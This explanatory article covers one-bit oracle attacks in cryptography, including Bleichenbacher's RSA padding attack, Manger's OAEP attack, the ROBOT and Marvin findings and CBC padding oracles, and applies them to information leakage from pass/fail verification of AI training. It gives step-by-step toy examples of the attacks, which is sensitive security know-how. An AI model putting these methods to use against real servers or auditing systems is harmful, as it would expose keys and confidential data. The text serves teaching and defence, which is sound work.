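# One-bit oracle attacks in cryptography and what they imply for pass/fail verification of AI training

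## How repeated yes/no answers can reveal a secret

A one-bit oracle attack recovers a secret from a system that gives only two possible answers, such as "accepted" and "rejected". The attacker sends the system many questions and works out the secret from the answers. Cryptographers have documented such attacks since 1998, when Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* showed how to read an encrypted message using a server that disclosed only whether each submitted message had the right format.

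These attacks now matter for AI governance too, because several researchers have proposed services that would check how a company or a state trained an AI model without showing an outsider the model, the data or the code. The outsider would receive only a verdict, meaning a pass/fail result or something similarly short. Such a verdict could disclose more than it seems to. Attackers have used server error messages to recover whole encrypted messages, even though each error message seemed to disclose almost nothing.

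Encryption uses a key to turn a readable message into a scrambled one, called the ciphertext. Someone who copies the ciphertext off a network but lacks the secret key needed to decrypt it should learn nothing useful about the message. But a server that holds this key has to decrypt whatever arrives, and it often checks that the result has the expected form. If the server returns an error when the check fails, anyone who can send it ciphertexts learns one fact about the hidden content of each.

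Cryptographers call such a server an oracle, meaning a system that answers an attacker's queries using a secret the attacker does not have. The server's owner usually does not realize it is acting as one. A query is adaptive if the attacker chooses it based on earlier answers. A single answer rules out only some of the possible secrets, which seldom helps the attacker much. The danger comes from accumulating answers, especially when the attacker can choose each new query to narrow down the secrets that remain.

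### Counting the answers

Suppose someone picks a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000 and will answer only yes or no. A sensible first question is whether the number is greater than 500,000, because either answer removes half a million candidates. Each later question splits the remaining range at its midpoint. After ten questions at most 977 candidates remain, after fifteen at most 31, and after nineteen at most two, so the twentieth question identifies the number. *Information, decisions and bits* (Stone, 2015) works through the same game with a vocabulary of 1,048,576 words, which is exactly 2^20.

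Nineteen yes/no questions are not enough to guarantee identifying one candidate among a million. The answers can form only 2^19 = 524,288 different patterns, so some candidates must share a pattern, and the questioner cannot tell those apart. In general, k yes/no answers separate at most 2^k possibilities. A secret of n bits (n binary digits) has 2^n possible values, so if all of them are equally likely, an attacker needs at least n answers to be certain of finding it. An attacker who stops early, after k answers, can still guess, but the guess is right with probability at most 2^(k−n), which halves with each missing answer.

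Adaptive queries do not raise this limit, since the attacker still ends up with one of 2^k patterns of answers. The number game does not require them, because the questioner could fix all the questions in advance by writing each candidate as 20 binary digits and asking about each digit. Adaptivity matters when the attacker can ask only certain kinds of questions and has to use earlier answers to construct useful ones.

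The rule extends to longer answers. If a system has m possible replies, then k replies can distinguish at most m^k possibilities, or k × log2(m) bits. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) gives the same rule for computer programs, where a function can leak at most the logarithm of the number of distinct outputs it can produce. Error messages and refusals count as outputs, as do delays that the attacker can time.

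*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) applies this to a system in which a language model inspects private files and may reply only true, false, unsure or error. Each reply carries at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits per session, far too little to reveal a 256-bit cryptographic key. But four sessions could leak up to 320 bits, so such a cap protects the key only if someone also tracks the total across sessions.

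Numerical answers leak a secret faster than yes/no answers. *AuditLock* (2026), a paper on auditing synthetic data, points out that limiting the number of queries alone protects nothing, because the leak depends on the information in the answers, "their precision times their number". In its simulations, which had between 200 and 800 hidden labels, a standard optimisation method recovered every label from 0.6 numerical answers per label. That would be impossible with yes/no answers and random labels, because each label holds at least one bit and each answer gives at most one. Reporting only pass or fail instead of a detailed result therefore slows the leak but does not stop it.

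### Why most attacks cost more than the minimum

The counting rule gives a floor on the attacker's cost, and most attackers never get near it. To reach the floor, every answer has to carry a full bit, which happens only when the question splits the remaining possibilities into two equally likely halves. If "yes" has probability p, the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1−p) log2(1−p)

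bits. This equals 1 when p is one half and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes predictable. As Stone points out, a player of twenty questions who asks whether the word is in the dictionary has wasted a turn.

A password check is the extreme case, because an attacker at a login page can only ask whether the password is one particular string. For a random 64-bit password, *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) puts the information in one such check at about 3.5 × 10^−18 of a bit. A "yes" would reveal the whole password, but the attacker will almost never get one. The number game works the same way if the questioner asks "Is it 1?", then "Is it 2?", and so on. That takes about half a million questions on average instead of 20, although the secret is the same and every answer is still a yes or no.

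How much a one-bit oracle reveals therefore depends largely on how freely the attacker can choose the questions. A machine that will answer any true/false question about a file is at the opposite extreme from the login page. Rowstron concedes that a hostile user could treat his system as a "Boolean Oracle" of this kind, asking whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then the second, until L queries have extracted a secret of L bits. Restricting answers to true or false doesn't prevent this, so he adds the cap on questions.

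Oracles in cryptography mostly fall between these extremes. The attacker can submit altered ciphertexts and see which ones pass the server's check, but cannot ask about a chosen bit of the message. Bleichenbacher estimated that his attack on RSA encryption with a 1,024-bit modulus would need roughly 2^20 queries, or about a million. That is about a thousand times the minimum, but an ordinary computer with a network connection can easily send that many.

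Köpf and Basin showed how to calculate the gap between the theoretical minimum number of queries and the number an attacker needs in practice. Their model of adaptive attacks expresses the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the secret as a function of the number of interactions with the system. This is more useful for setting a query limit than the minimum alone, because it accounts for which questions the system permits. If few enough answers are wrong, the attacker can still recover the secret, but needs extra queries to check earlier answers.

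### What a training verification service would do

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) survey how rival states might check each other's compliance with rules on AI. Such rules might limit the computation used in a training run or require certain tests before a developer deploys a model. The prover is the developer or state whose training run is being checked and whose secrets are at risk. The verifier is the party that wants assurance about the run and receives the verdict. No such verification system is operational yet, and Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

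The proposals differ, but several follow a pattern that starts with a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes data now without revealing it and lets someone check it later. A commitment is usually built from a hash, a fingerprint computed by a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The prover hands over the fingerprint and keeps the data. If the prover later produces different data, its fingerprint will not match the one handed over.

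But a bare hash hides only what an outsider cannot guess. If the data must be one of a thousand known files, the outsider can hash all thousand and compare, so careful schemes add random bits to the data before hashing it. The prover can also commit to a long list at once with a Merkle tree, then reveal one entry and prove it is the original without revealing the rest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree in this way.

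Once the verifier has the commitments, it picks a random sample of them, and the prover has to supply the matching data. The data goes into an auditing environment, a set of isolated computers that examine the confidential evidence and release only the verdict. The main test there is re-execution, which means repeating a sampled part of the training run to see whether it gives the recorded result. Repeating the whole run would take about as much computation as the original training. Committing first and sampling afterwards is an established approach; *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on auditing outsourced fine-tuning, traces it to VeriML, a 2021 system.

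Both sides have to trust the auditing environment, and designs differ in how they establish that trust. Some rely on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the isolation holds even against the machine's owner, and a remote party can get cryptographic proof that the agreed program is running inside. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that rival states would ever trust a commercial chip that far, and proposes that each side bring its own computers and compare their results before anything leaves the room.

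A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could remove the need for the room. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove, for every update step in a training run, that the trainer carried it out on the committed data and weights. The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) rates training as substantially harder to prove than a single use of a finished model, because training is long, often randomised, and each step depends on the one before. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a fallback for when they mature.

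All these tools protect the evidence, perhaps very well, but they still reveal the verdict, because the verifier is supposed to receive it. Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals that its statement is true, so a verifier who can choose one statement after another can learn up to one bit from each. For example, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a scheme, ZkAudit, in which auditors can request any function of the training data and weights after the developer has committed to them. How much such a scheme leaks depends on which functions the developer agrees to answer and how long the answers are, and the cryptography does not determine either of these.

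### The verifier as the possible attacker

The secrets include the model's weights, training data, code and hyperparameters. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Training data and code are valuable in themselves. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes before training, such as how far each step may move the weights, and finding good ones can take a long series of expensive experiments. In Cankaya's worst case, the verifier is a foreign government that colludes with its own companies and wants to steal all of this.

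The operator of an ordinary server can block a stranger who sends a million malformed messages. The verifier, however, is entitled to answers, and a prover who stops giving them looks like a cheat. The verifier also has a legitimate reason to keep the choice of sample unpredictable, because a prover who knew in advance which parts of the run would be checked could prepare those parts honestly and break the rules elsewhere. Some of the freedom that makes a check hard to evade would therefore also be useful to an attacker.

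The severity of the leak depends heavily on the length of the secret. A model with 100 billion weights stored at 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, which would take about 50,000 years to extract at one perfectly informative verdict per second. Weights are not random, so they can be compressed somewhat, but not nearly enough to make the attack practical. A hyperparameter with eight plausible values, by contrast, takes only three well-chosen answers. Cankaya warns that in the auditing environment "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential", which seems right for short secrets but plainly too pessimistic for direct theft of the weights. The exception is when a short key protects the weights. If the auditing environment holds a 256-bit key to an encrypted copy of them, and the verifier has obtained that copy by other means, 256 well-chosen answers are enough to reveal the whole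 model.

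## Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA encryption

RSA is a public-key system, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. Because RSA is slow, a sender normally encrypts the message with a faster cipher and uses RSA only to send that cipher's key. One-bit oracles most threaten secrets like this key, which are short but unlock something much larger. Bleichenbacher's attack recovers the key, which can then be used to decrypt the whole message.

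### RSA and its malleability

To set up RSA, the owner picks two large prime numbers and publishes their product n, called the modulus, together with a number e. The owner also computes a private number d. A sender writes the message as a number m smaller than n and encrypts it as

c = m^e mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The owner chooses d so that c^d mod n gives m back. Nobody knows a practical way to compute d from n and e when the primes are large enough.

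With the toy primes 61 and 53, n is 3233. If e is 17, then d can be 2753. The message m = 65 encrypts to 65^17 mod 3233 = 2790, which decrypts to 2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65.

RSA in this plain form is malleable, meaning that an attacker can alter a ciphertext so that the hidden message changes in a known way. Without knowing the message m, the attacker can pick a number s, compute s^e mod n from the public key and multiply the ciphertext by it. Since m^e · s^e = (m·s)^e, the result is a valid encryption of m·s mod n. In the toy example, where the message is 65, the attacker can double it by multiplying the ciphertext by 2^17 mod 3233 = 1752. The new ciphertext is 2790 × 1752 mod 3233 = 3017, which decrypts to 130.

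If the owner decrypted the altered ciphertext and returned the result, the attacker could divide it by s to get m. Cryptographers knew this long before 1998, but most considered it a theoretical weakness because real servers do not return decrypted messages. Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker needs far less than a full decryption.

### Warming up with an oracle for half the range

Suppose a server decrypts any ciphertext and reveals only whether the result lies in the lower half of the range from 0 to n − 1. The attacker first sends the original ciphertext, and the answer rules out half the candidates for the plaintext m. Next the attacker sends the ciphertext for 2m, which decrypts to 2m if m is in the lower half and to 2m − n if m is in the upper half. In both cases, the new answer shows which quarter of the range m is in. Each further doubling halves the remaining range again.

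The attack runs as follows for n = 3233 and m = 65. The attacker sees the answers in the fourth column but never sees the third column.

| Query | Multiplier s | 65·s mod 3233 | Half | Range left for m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 | lower | 0–1616 |
| 2 | 2 | 130 | lower | 0–808 |
| 3 | 4 | 260 | lower | 0–404 |
| 4 | 8 | 520 | lower | 0–202 |
| 5 | 16 | 1040 | lower | 0–101 |
| 6 | 32 | 2080 | upper | 51–101 |
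| 7 | 64 | 927 | lower | 51–75 |
| 8 | 128 | 1854 | upper | 64–75 |
| 9 | 256 | 475 | lower | 64–69 |
| 10 | 512 | 950 | lower | 64–66 |
| 11 | 1024 | 1900 | upper | 65–66 |
| 12 | 2048 | 567 | lower | 65 |

The attacker needs at least twelve answers here, since 2^11 is less than 3233. For a 1,024-bit modulus, the same attack takes about 1,024 queries. The multipliers are the same for every message, so the attacker can fix them all in advance, as in the number game. A ban on adaptive queries would therefore not stop this attack.

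An oracle for the last bit of the message is just as dangerous. Because the modulus n is odd, 2m mod n is even if 2m is less than n and odd if 2m is greater than n. Someone who can learn whether a decrypted number is odd or even can therefore learn which half of the range m is in. Bleichenbacher credits Goldwasser, Micali and Tong with discovering that the last bit is as hard to protect as the whole message, a result they published in 1982. Servers don't normally reveal whether a decrypted number is odd, so the practical question was whether an answer they do give would be enough.

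### The format check as an oracle

The one-bit answer in Bleichenbacher's attack is whether a decrypted message has the format required by PKCS #1 version 1.5, a standard for preparing a message before RSA encrypts it. If the modulus is k bytes long, the sender builds a k-byte block that starts with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes of padding, another 00 to mark the end of the padding, and then the data. After decrypting, the receiver checks for this structure. Bleichenbacher calls a ciphertext "conforming" if its decryption passes.

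A block is also a number, so its first two bytes fix its approximate size. Let B = 2^(8(k−2)). Any block that starts with 00 02 is at least 2B and less than 3B. If the attacker multiplies the hidden message by s and the server accepts the result, the attacker learns that

2B ≤ m·s mod n < 3B.

This means m·s − r·n lies between 2B and 3B for some whole number r, so m lies between (2B + r·n)/s and (3B + r·n)/s. The attacker doesn't know r, but earlier answers rule out most of its possible values.

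A small example shows how these inequalities narrow down the message. With n still 3233 and B set to 100, the server accepts any message from 200 to 299. The hidden message is 234. The attacker already knows that it is in the accepted range, because a legitimate sender encrypted it. Multipliers from 2 to 10 cannot succeed, because they push every candidate above 299 without reaching 3233, so the attacker begins at 11. The server rejects the results for 11 to 14 and accepts the result for 15, because 15 × 234 = 3510, which leaves a remainder of 277 when divided by 3233. The only r that fits is 1, which narrows the message to the numbers from 229 to 235.

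The attacker now knows enough to choose multipliers that have a good chance of being accepted. Bleichenbacher's rule gives 43, 56 and 57, which the server rejects, and then 70, which it accepts, leaving only 234 and 235 as possible messages. The attacker next tries 153, which would turn 234 into 239, inside the band, and 235 into 392, outside it. The server accepts, so the attacker knows after ten queries that the message is 234.

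The real attack works the same way, except that the first accepted multiplier usually leaves several separate ranges, one for each possible r. The attacker then tries larger multipliers in order until a second one is accepted, which with high probability leaves only one range. After that, each accepted multiplier cuts the range roughly in half.

### Where the million queries go

Real servers rarely accept random ciphertexts. For a typical modulus, about one random number in 65,536 starts with 00 02, and the rest of its structure must also be valid. Bleichenbacher estimates the chance that the rest is valid at 0.18 or more for keys of at least 512 bits. At the low end, about one random ciphertext in 364,000 passes, so by the formula for H(p), each query carries only about 0.00005 of a bit.

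His estimate for the whole attack is

3/P + 16k/Q

queries, where P is the chance that a random ciphertext conforms and Q is the chance that a block starting with 00 02 also has the rest of the format. For a 1,024-bit key, k is 128. With Q = 0.18 the first term comes to about 1.09 million queries and the second to about 11,000. Nearly all the cost therefore lies in finding the first few acceptances. The halving phase, which does most of the work of identifying the message, costs about 1 percent of the total.

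This made the million-query figure a poor guide to safety, because a better way of finding the first acceptances would greatly reduce the number of queries. The figure also depends on details a designer might think irrelevant, such as the exact length of the modulus. Bleichenbacher calculated that a modulus of 8k − 7 bits would need only about 2^13 (roughly 8,000) queries, because many more random numbers would then start with the right bytes. He tested the attack on 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, using an oracle he had written himself, and it took between 300,000 and 2 million queries.

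### What the attacker gets

The attacker supplies a number c and obtains c^d mod n, the result of applying the private key to c, without learning the private exponent d. The attacker must run the attack again for each new ciphertext.

With a single operation, the attacker can decrypt the key of a connection recorded earlier, provided the server still uses the same RSA key. The attacker can also use the operation to forge a signature, since signing with RSA is the same calculation as decrypting. The number to be signed is not normally in the encryption format, so the attacker first tries multiplying it by random values until the server accepts the result. This extra search, called blinding, is one of the three searches in the first term of the estimate.

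The oracle was a server running SSL 3.0, the protocol that protected web connections in 1998. At the start of a connection, the browser chose a random secret, encrypted it with the server's RSA key and sent it to the server. If the decrypted message had the wrong format, the server sent an alert and closed the connection. The browser later had to prove that it knew the secret, which an attacker could not do, but by then the server had already revealed whether the format was right.

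Bleichenbacher also described two less obvious oracles. In one, the server checks a signature after the format and returns different error messages for a bad format and a bad signature. In the other, the messages are identical, but checking the signature takes extra time, so a slow rejection reveals that the format was correct. Hal Finney tested three SSL servers for Bleichenbacher. The first checked only the format, the second checked more but returned distinguishable alerts, and the third did not reveal whether the format was correct.

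### How the cost fell

Version 2.0 of PKCS #1 introduced a replacement format called OAEP (Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding). It scrambles the message and adds an integrity check, so an attacker who alters a ciphertext has essentially no chance of producing one that the server accepts. OAEP can still leave an oracle, because the block begins with a 00 byte, which keeps the number below n, and the receiver tests that byte before the integrity check.

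Manger's *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* assumes an attacker who can tell those two failures apart. All the attacker's queries fail, but the type of failure shows whether m·s mod n is below 2^(8(k−1)). The attacker doubles the multiplier s until the product m·s passes that boundary, then raises s in steps until the product passes n. After that, the attacker can choose each query so that the boundary falls near the middle of the remaining range for m, and each answer gives nearly one bit of information.

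The attack takes a little over log2(n) queries, which Manger puts at about 1,100 for a 1,024-bit key and 2,200 for a 2,048-bit key. So whenever the two failures looked different to an attacker, the safer format allowed an attack that needed roughly a thousandth of the queries Bleichenbacher had estimated for his.

The standard had already told programmers to return the same error message for both errors. Manger objected that many small slips would undo this. A spelling difference between the two messages is enough, as is a detailed entry in a log file that people without access to the private key can read. Response time can also reveal which error occurred, because the attacker can attach parameters of any length, which many implementations would process only after the first test had passed. Manger wrote that 10 megabytes of parameters would make the delay long enough to time with a wristwatch.

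Attacks on the original format also came to need far fewer queries. *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks On Cryptographic Hardware* (Steel, Bardou and colleagues, 2012) measured Bleichenbacher's algorithm on ciphertexts that already had the right format and so needed no blinding. For 1,024-bit keys, it took a median of 163,183 queries. The paper's improved version took a median of 14,501, though its mean was 49,001 because a few runs were very long.

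They avoided most of these queries by narrowing the range before searching for the first multiplier. Besides multiplying the hidden message m by s, an attacker can multiply it by a fraction u/t, using the number that acts as 1/t mod n. If t divides m, the result is a whole number close to m, which may well still have the right format. In the miniature example, 234 × 7/6 = 273, which the server accepts, so the attacker learns that m is divisible by 6 and no greater than 256. The narrower range rules out whole stretches of multipliers, which the attacker can then skip. They combined these methods with an earlier improvement by Klíma, Pokorný and Rosa.

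The number of queries the attacker needed also depended on how carefully the device checked the format. *The “Million Message Attack” in 15,000 Messages* (Bardou, Focardi and colleagues, 2013) describes devices that accepted a block with too little padding, or with no 00 byte after it. Such a device accepts more altered messages, so the attacker finds useful multipliers sooner. Against the most lenient type, the median fell to 3,768 queries. The SecurID 800 token, made by the company RSA, was of this type. RSA planned to make the token follow the standard properly, which would slow the attack but not prevent it.

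| Attack on a 1,024-bit key | Typical number of queries |
|---|---|
| Bleichenbacher's estimate, any ciphertext | about 1,000,000 |
| Bleichenbacher's algorithm, valid ciphertext (Steel and colleagues) | 163,183 (median) |
| Improved algorithm, standard format check (Steel and colleagues) | 14,501 (median) |
| Improved algorithm, most lenient check (Steel and colleagues) | 3,768 (median) |
| Manger's attack on OAEP | about 1,100 |
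| Ideal half-range oracle | about 1,024 |

These savings made the attack practical on slow hardware. Steel and colleagues targeted security tokens and smartcards, which can import an encrypted key for internal use and return an error if its padding is wrong. For keys stored permanently on the device, the attack took 13 minutes on the SecurID 800 and 92 minutes on a Gemalto Cyberflex card. The SecurID also supported OAEP, but it allowed the old format with the same key, so an attacker could use the old format's errors to decrypt OAEP messages.

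Estonia's electronic identity card was slower to attack. Bardou and colleagues report a median of about 10 hours to decrypt a message under a 2,048-bit key and about 65 hours to forge a signature. The attack did not work on the card's second key pair, which Estonians use for legally binding signatures. The software that came with the card wrote padding errors to a log file that any user of the computer could read. Manger had warned about this kind of leak eleven years earlier.

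### Why hiding the error kept failing

The designers of TLS, the successor to SSL, kept the old format after 1998 for compatibility and tried to remove the oracle. Their countermeasure is a form of implicit rejection, which means answering an invalid query with a random-looking result instead of an error. The server generates a random secret, then tries to decrypt the one it received. If the format is right, the server continues with the decrypted secret, and if not, it continues with the random one. The attacker knows neither secret, so the connection fails at the next step either way, and the server sends the same alert. A web server can do this because it doesn't have to tell a stranger why a connection failed, but a verifier of AI training is supposed to receive a truthful answer.

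The method works only if an outsider cannot tell the two cases apart. Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, trace how the designers of TLS tried to achieve this with instructions that became longer and more complicated in every version. TLS 1.0, published in 1999, left unclear what a server should do if the decrypted secret contained the wrong protocol version number. In 2003, Klíma, Pokorný and Rosa turned the resulting errors into a new oracle. A server that generated the random secret only after finding a bad format also took slightly longer in that case. TLS 1.1 included changes meant to fix both problems, and TLS 1.2 gave programmers a choice of two procedures, each with further variations.

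Implicit rejection can also fail because of what the server does with the random key afterwards. *Bleichenbacher's Attack Strikes again* (Jager, Schinzel and Somorovsky, 2012) describes an attack on XML Encryption, a standard for protecting structured documents. The attacker can send an encrypted key together with an encrypted payload. A very large payload lengthens the decryption that follows a valid key, which makes the time difference easy to measure. The attack took 200 minutes when attacker and server were on the same machine and less than a week over the internet.

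In their second attack, Jager and colleagues altered the payload, exploiting the malleability of a cipher mode called CBC, and learned from the server's reactions whether the encrypted key was valid. Substituting a random key did not prevent the attack, which took less than five days. This countermeasure still seemed sufficient to them within TLS itself, but few people had checked whether servers on the internet implemented it properly.

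### ROBOT's scan of the web

Böck and colleagues made that check in 2017. Their scanner downloaded a server's public key and used it to encrypt five test messages. One was correct, and each of the other four had a different error: the wrong opening bytes, a 00 byte in the wrong place, no 00 byte after the padding, or the wrong version number. A server that followed the countermeasure would react to all five identically, so any difference pointed to an oracle. The scanner needed only a handful of connections, while a full attack would have needed many thousands.

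If the first reactions all matched, the scanner sent the messages again but left out the last part of the normal exchange. Some servers waited for the missing part if the encrypted secret had the right format and closed the connection if it didn't. The scanner therefore recorded the number of alerts, broken connections and timeouts as well as the content of each alert. It repeated every suspicious test to reduce false alarms from unreliable networks.

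Böck and colleagues scanned the million most popular domains on Alexa's list, with and without the "www" prefix, and found 27,965 vulnerable hosts, or 2.8 percent. Of the top 100 domains, 27 were vulnerable, including Facebook and PayPal. The team attributes this higher rate to the popularity of equipment from F5, a maker of network appliances, among large sites. About 21,000 of the vulnerable hosts behaved like F5 products. The team describes all these counts as rough estimates because the scanner changed during the study and some site owners were already installing fixes.

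Servers often revealed whether a message was valid through trivial differences in their responses. Some F5 products sent one alert for a valid message and two identical alerts for an invalid one. Citrix equipment reset the connection in one case and let it time out in the other. Checking only that the alert text was the same would have missed both differences. Facebook used OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that implemented the countermeasure correctly, but Facebook's own patch had broken the countermeasure. Facebook's first repair removed the difference in alerts, but the research team then found another oracle by leaving out the end of the exchange.

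To prove that the attack worked, Böck and colleagues used Facebook's server to sign a message with the private key of its web certificate. They used Bleichenbacher's original algorithm without the improvements from 2012, and sent one query at a time. They did not obtain the private key or try to decrypt any user's traffic.

The danger to a site depended on how it used RSA. If the browser encrypted its secret with the server's RSA key, an attacker could record the traffic and decrypt it later, with no time limit. Many modern connections used RSA only to sign a fresh key exchange, so an attacker had to forge a signature in the few seconds before the browser timed out. Böck and colleagues believed a well-equipped attacker could do this against fast servers, but they did not try it.

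A secure server was also exposed if it shared a key with a vulnerable one. For example, WhatsApp's main website was not itself vulnerable, but several of its subdomains were, and they held a certificate that was also valid for the main site.

### Marvin and the withdrawal of RSA key transport

ROBOT looked only for differences that a scanner could detect without precise timing. A server that sends identical messages could pass and still leak information, because it may take slightly longer to handle some decrypted numbers than others. Böck and colleagues described one cause in OpenSSL, where the arithmetic ran a little faster if the decrypted number began with zero bytes. They were unsure whether anyone could exploit such a small difference.

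In *Everlasting ROBOT* (2023), Hubert Kario, a researcher at the software company Red Hat, successfully attacked several implementations using only the time they took to decrypt. Kario called the method the Marvin attack. A single measurement over a network reveals very little because random delays hide the signal, so Kario took many measurements and compared them in pairs with statistical tests that a few extreme delays cannot easily distort. According to Red Hat, the attack can decrypt ciphertexts captured earlier and forge signatures.

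Several of the libraries that Kario tested had already received fixes for this type of attack. Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack* lists an earlier fix in M2Crypto, a Python library, as ineffective, and one in Mozilla's NSS library as a significant but incomplete improvement. The same list includes the Linux kernel and Node.js, which many websites run on. Red Hat warns that most applications that rely on OpenSSL received only workarounds and may still be vulnerable when they use smartcards or separate hardware to hold their keys. A programmer who has made the error messages identical cannot easily see that the timing still differs, which helps explain why the flaw lasted so long and is one reason Kario published his testing tools.

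Böck and colleagues had already concluded that TLS should stop using RSA to send secrets, because "it is a bad strategy to counter cryptographic attacks with workarounds". The designers of TLS 1.3 had removed this use of RSA, known as RSA key transport, early in their work. But many servers still offered TLS 1.2 for older devices, and if such a server is vulnerable, an attacker can also use it against newer protocols that share its key. Websites could already drop RSA key transport with little disruption in 2018, when the internet company Cloudflare told the ROBOT team that only about 1 percent of connections to its hosts used it. Dropping it for email was harder, because some old Android phones still depended on it.

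In July 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, deprecated RSA key transport in TLS 1.2. The new Proposed Standard is the final version of Aviram (2025), *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2*, which was still a draft in June 2025. It amends 17 earlier standards. TLS 1.0 and 1.1 had already lost official support, so no current version of the protocol now endorses the key exchange that Bleichenbacher attacked in 1998. Some servers still offer it, however, and the new standard does not cover smartcards, encrypted documents or other systems that use the same format outside TLS.

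## Padding-oracle attacks on CBC encryption

Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) showed that a format check can also let an attacker defeat the faster cipher that encrypts the message itself. Without ever learning the key, the attacker copies an encrypted message, sends altered versions to the server, and works out the message one byte at a time from whether the server rejects the padding at the end of each version.

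### Chaining and padding

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble blocks of a fixed size, which is 8 bytes for the older cipher DES and 16 for its successor AES. Encrypting every block separately would turn identical blocks into identical ciphertext and reveal repetitions in the message. Cipher block chaining (CBC) avoids this by mixing each block with the ciphertext of the previous one.

The mixing operation is XOR, written ⊕. It compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match, so applying the same value twice restores the original. If P1, P2 and so on are the blocks of the message, and C1, C2 and so on are the ciphertext blocks, then the sender computes

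Ci = E(Pi ⊕ Ci−1)

and the receiver reverses it with

Pi = D(Ci) ⊕ Ci−1,

where E and D are encryption and decryption with the secret key. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender mixes it with a separate starting value.

The second formula makes CBC malleable. If an attacker alters Ci−1 and leaves Ci alone, D(Ci) stays the same, so flipping a bit in Ci−1 flips the same bit in Pi. For example, computers usually store the digit 1 as the byte 31 and 9 as 39 in hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two digits from 0 to F. An attacker who knows where a 1 is in the message can XOR the matching byte of the previous ciphertext block with 08 to turn the 1 into a 9. The previous message block then decrypts to nonsense, but the attack below does not need it.

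Messages seldom fill a whole number of blocks, so the sender pads the last one. In the most common scheme, the value of each padding byte is the number of padding bytes. If one byte is missing, the sender adds 01, and if two are missing, 02 02. A message that ends at a block boundary gets a full extra block of padding, so the receiver always has something to remove. After decrypting, the receiver reads the last byte, checks that the right number of bytes have that value, and strips them off. If the receiver reports an error at this point, whoever sent the ciphertext learns something about how the decrypted message ended.

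### Recovering the last two bytes

Suppose a 16-byte message block ends in the letters "OK", which are the bytes 4F 4B, and the previous ciphertext block ends in A3 5C. The attacker knows A3 5C, because it travelled over the network, but not 4F 4B. The block cipher's output D(C) must end in EC 17, since EC ⊕ A3 = 4F and 17 ⊕ 5C = 4B. The attacker doesn't know EC 17 either, but can find it by sending the server an invented block followed by C.

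The attacker first looks for a final byte of the invented block that makes the decrypted block end in 01, which is always valid padding. The other bytes can have any value, and here the second-to-last starts at 00. The attacker sees the first and last columns of this table but not the middle one.

| Last two bytes of invented block | Last two bytes after decryption | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| 00 00 | EC 17 | invalid |
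| 00 01 | EC 16 | invalid |
| … | … | invalid |
| 00 16 | EC 01 | valid |
| *Now the attacker aims for 02 02* | | |
| 00 15 | EC 02 | invalid |
| 01 15 | ED 02 | invalid |
| … | … | invalid |
| EE 15 | 02 02 | valid |

The server accepts the 23rd attempt, in which the invented block ends in 16. The attacker concludes that the last byte of D(C) is 16 ⊕ 01 = 17. XORing this with the original 5C gives 4B, the letter K. There is a small chance that the decrypted block ended in 02 02 or a longer valid pattern instead. To rule this out, the attacker changes the invented block's second-to-last byte and resubmits, because only 01 padding stays valid after that change.

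To find the letter before it, the attacker aims for the ending 02 02. The attacker now knows that the last byte of D(C) is 17, so setting the last byte of the invented block to 17 ⊕ 02 = 15 makes the decrypted block end in 02. The attacker then tries values for the second-to-last byte until the server accepts EE, on the 239th attempt. The second-to-last byte of D(C) is therefore EE ⊕ 02 = EC, and the plaintext byte is EC ⊕ A3 = 4F, the letter O. For the third byte the attacker aims for 03 03 03, and so on to the start of the block.

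### Why the cost adds up so slowly

A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs about 128 queries on average to find the right one. A 16-byte block takes about 16 × 128 = 2,048 queries, and an 8-byte block takes about 1,024. A message of 1,000 characters fills 63 blocks of 16 bytes, so decrypting it takes about 129,000 queries.

Guessing a whole 16-byte block at once would take about 2^127 attempts. The padding check lets the attacker confirm each byte before moving on to the next, so a block takes sixteen separate searches of at most 256 guesses each. The total number of guesses therefore grows in proportion to the length of the message.

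In the CBC attack, each byte takes about the same number of queries, and the attacker can read it as soon as it is found. In Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA, the attacker can read little of the useful data until the search is almost over, because that data sits at the low end of one large number. The answers are also more informative in the CBC attack. A first guess at a byte has a 1 in 256 chance of being right, so by the formula for H(p) the answer carries about 0.037 of a bit, compared with about 0.00005 of a bit for a query in the RSA attack. Recovering a random block takes about sixteen times the theoretical minimum of 128 answers.

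*Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (Black and Urtubia, 2002) describes a shortcut for the last block of a message, which already has valid padding. Altering any padding byte except the final one makes the check fail, while altering a message byte does not. The attacker can find where the padding starts by binary search, as in the number game, which takes four queries for a 16-byte block.

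### Which servers revealed the error

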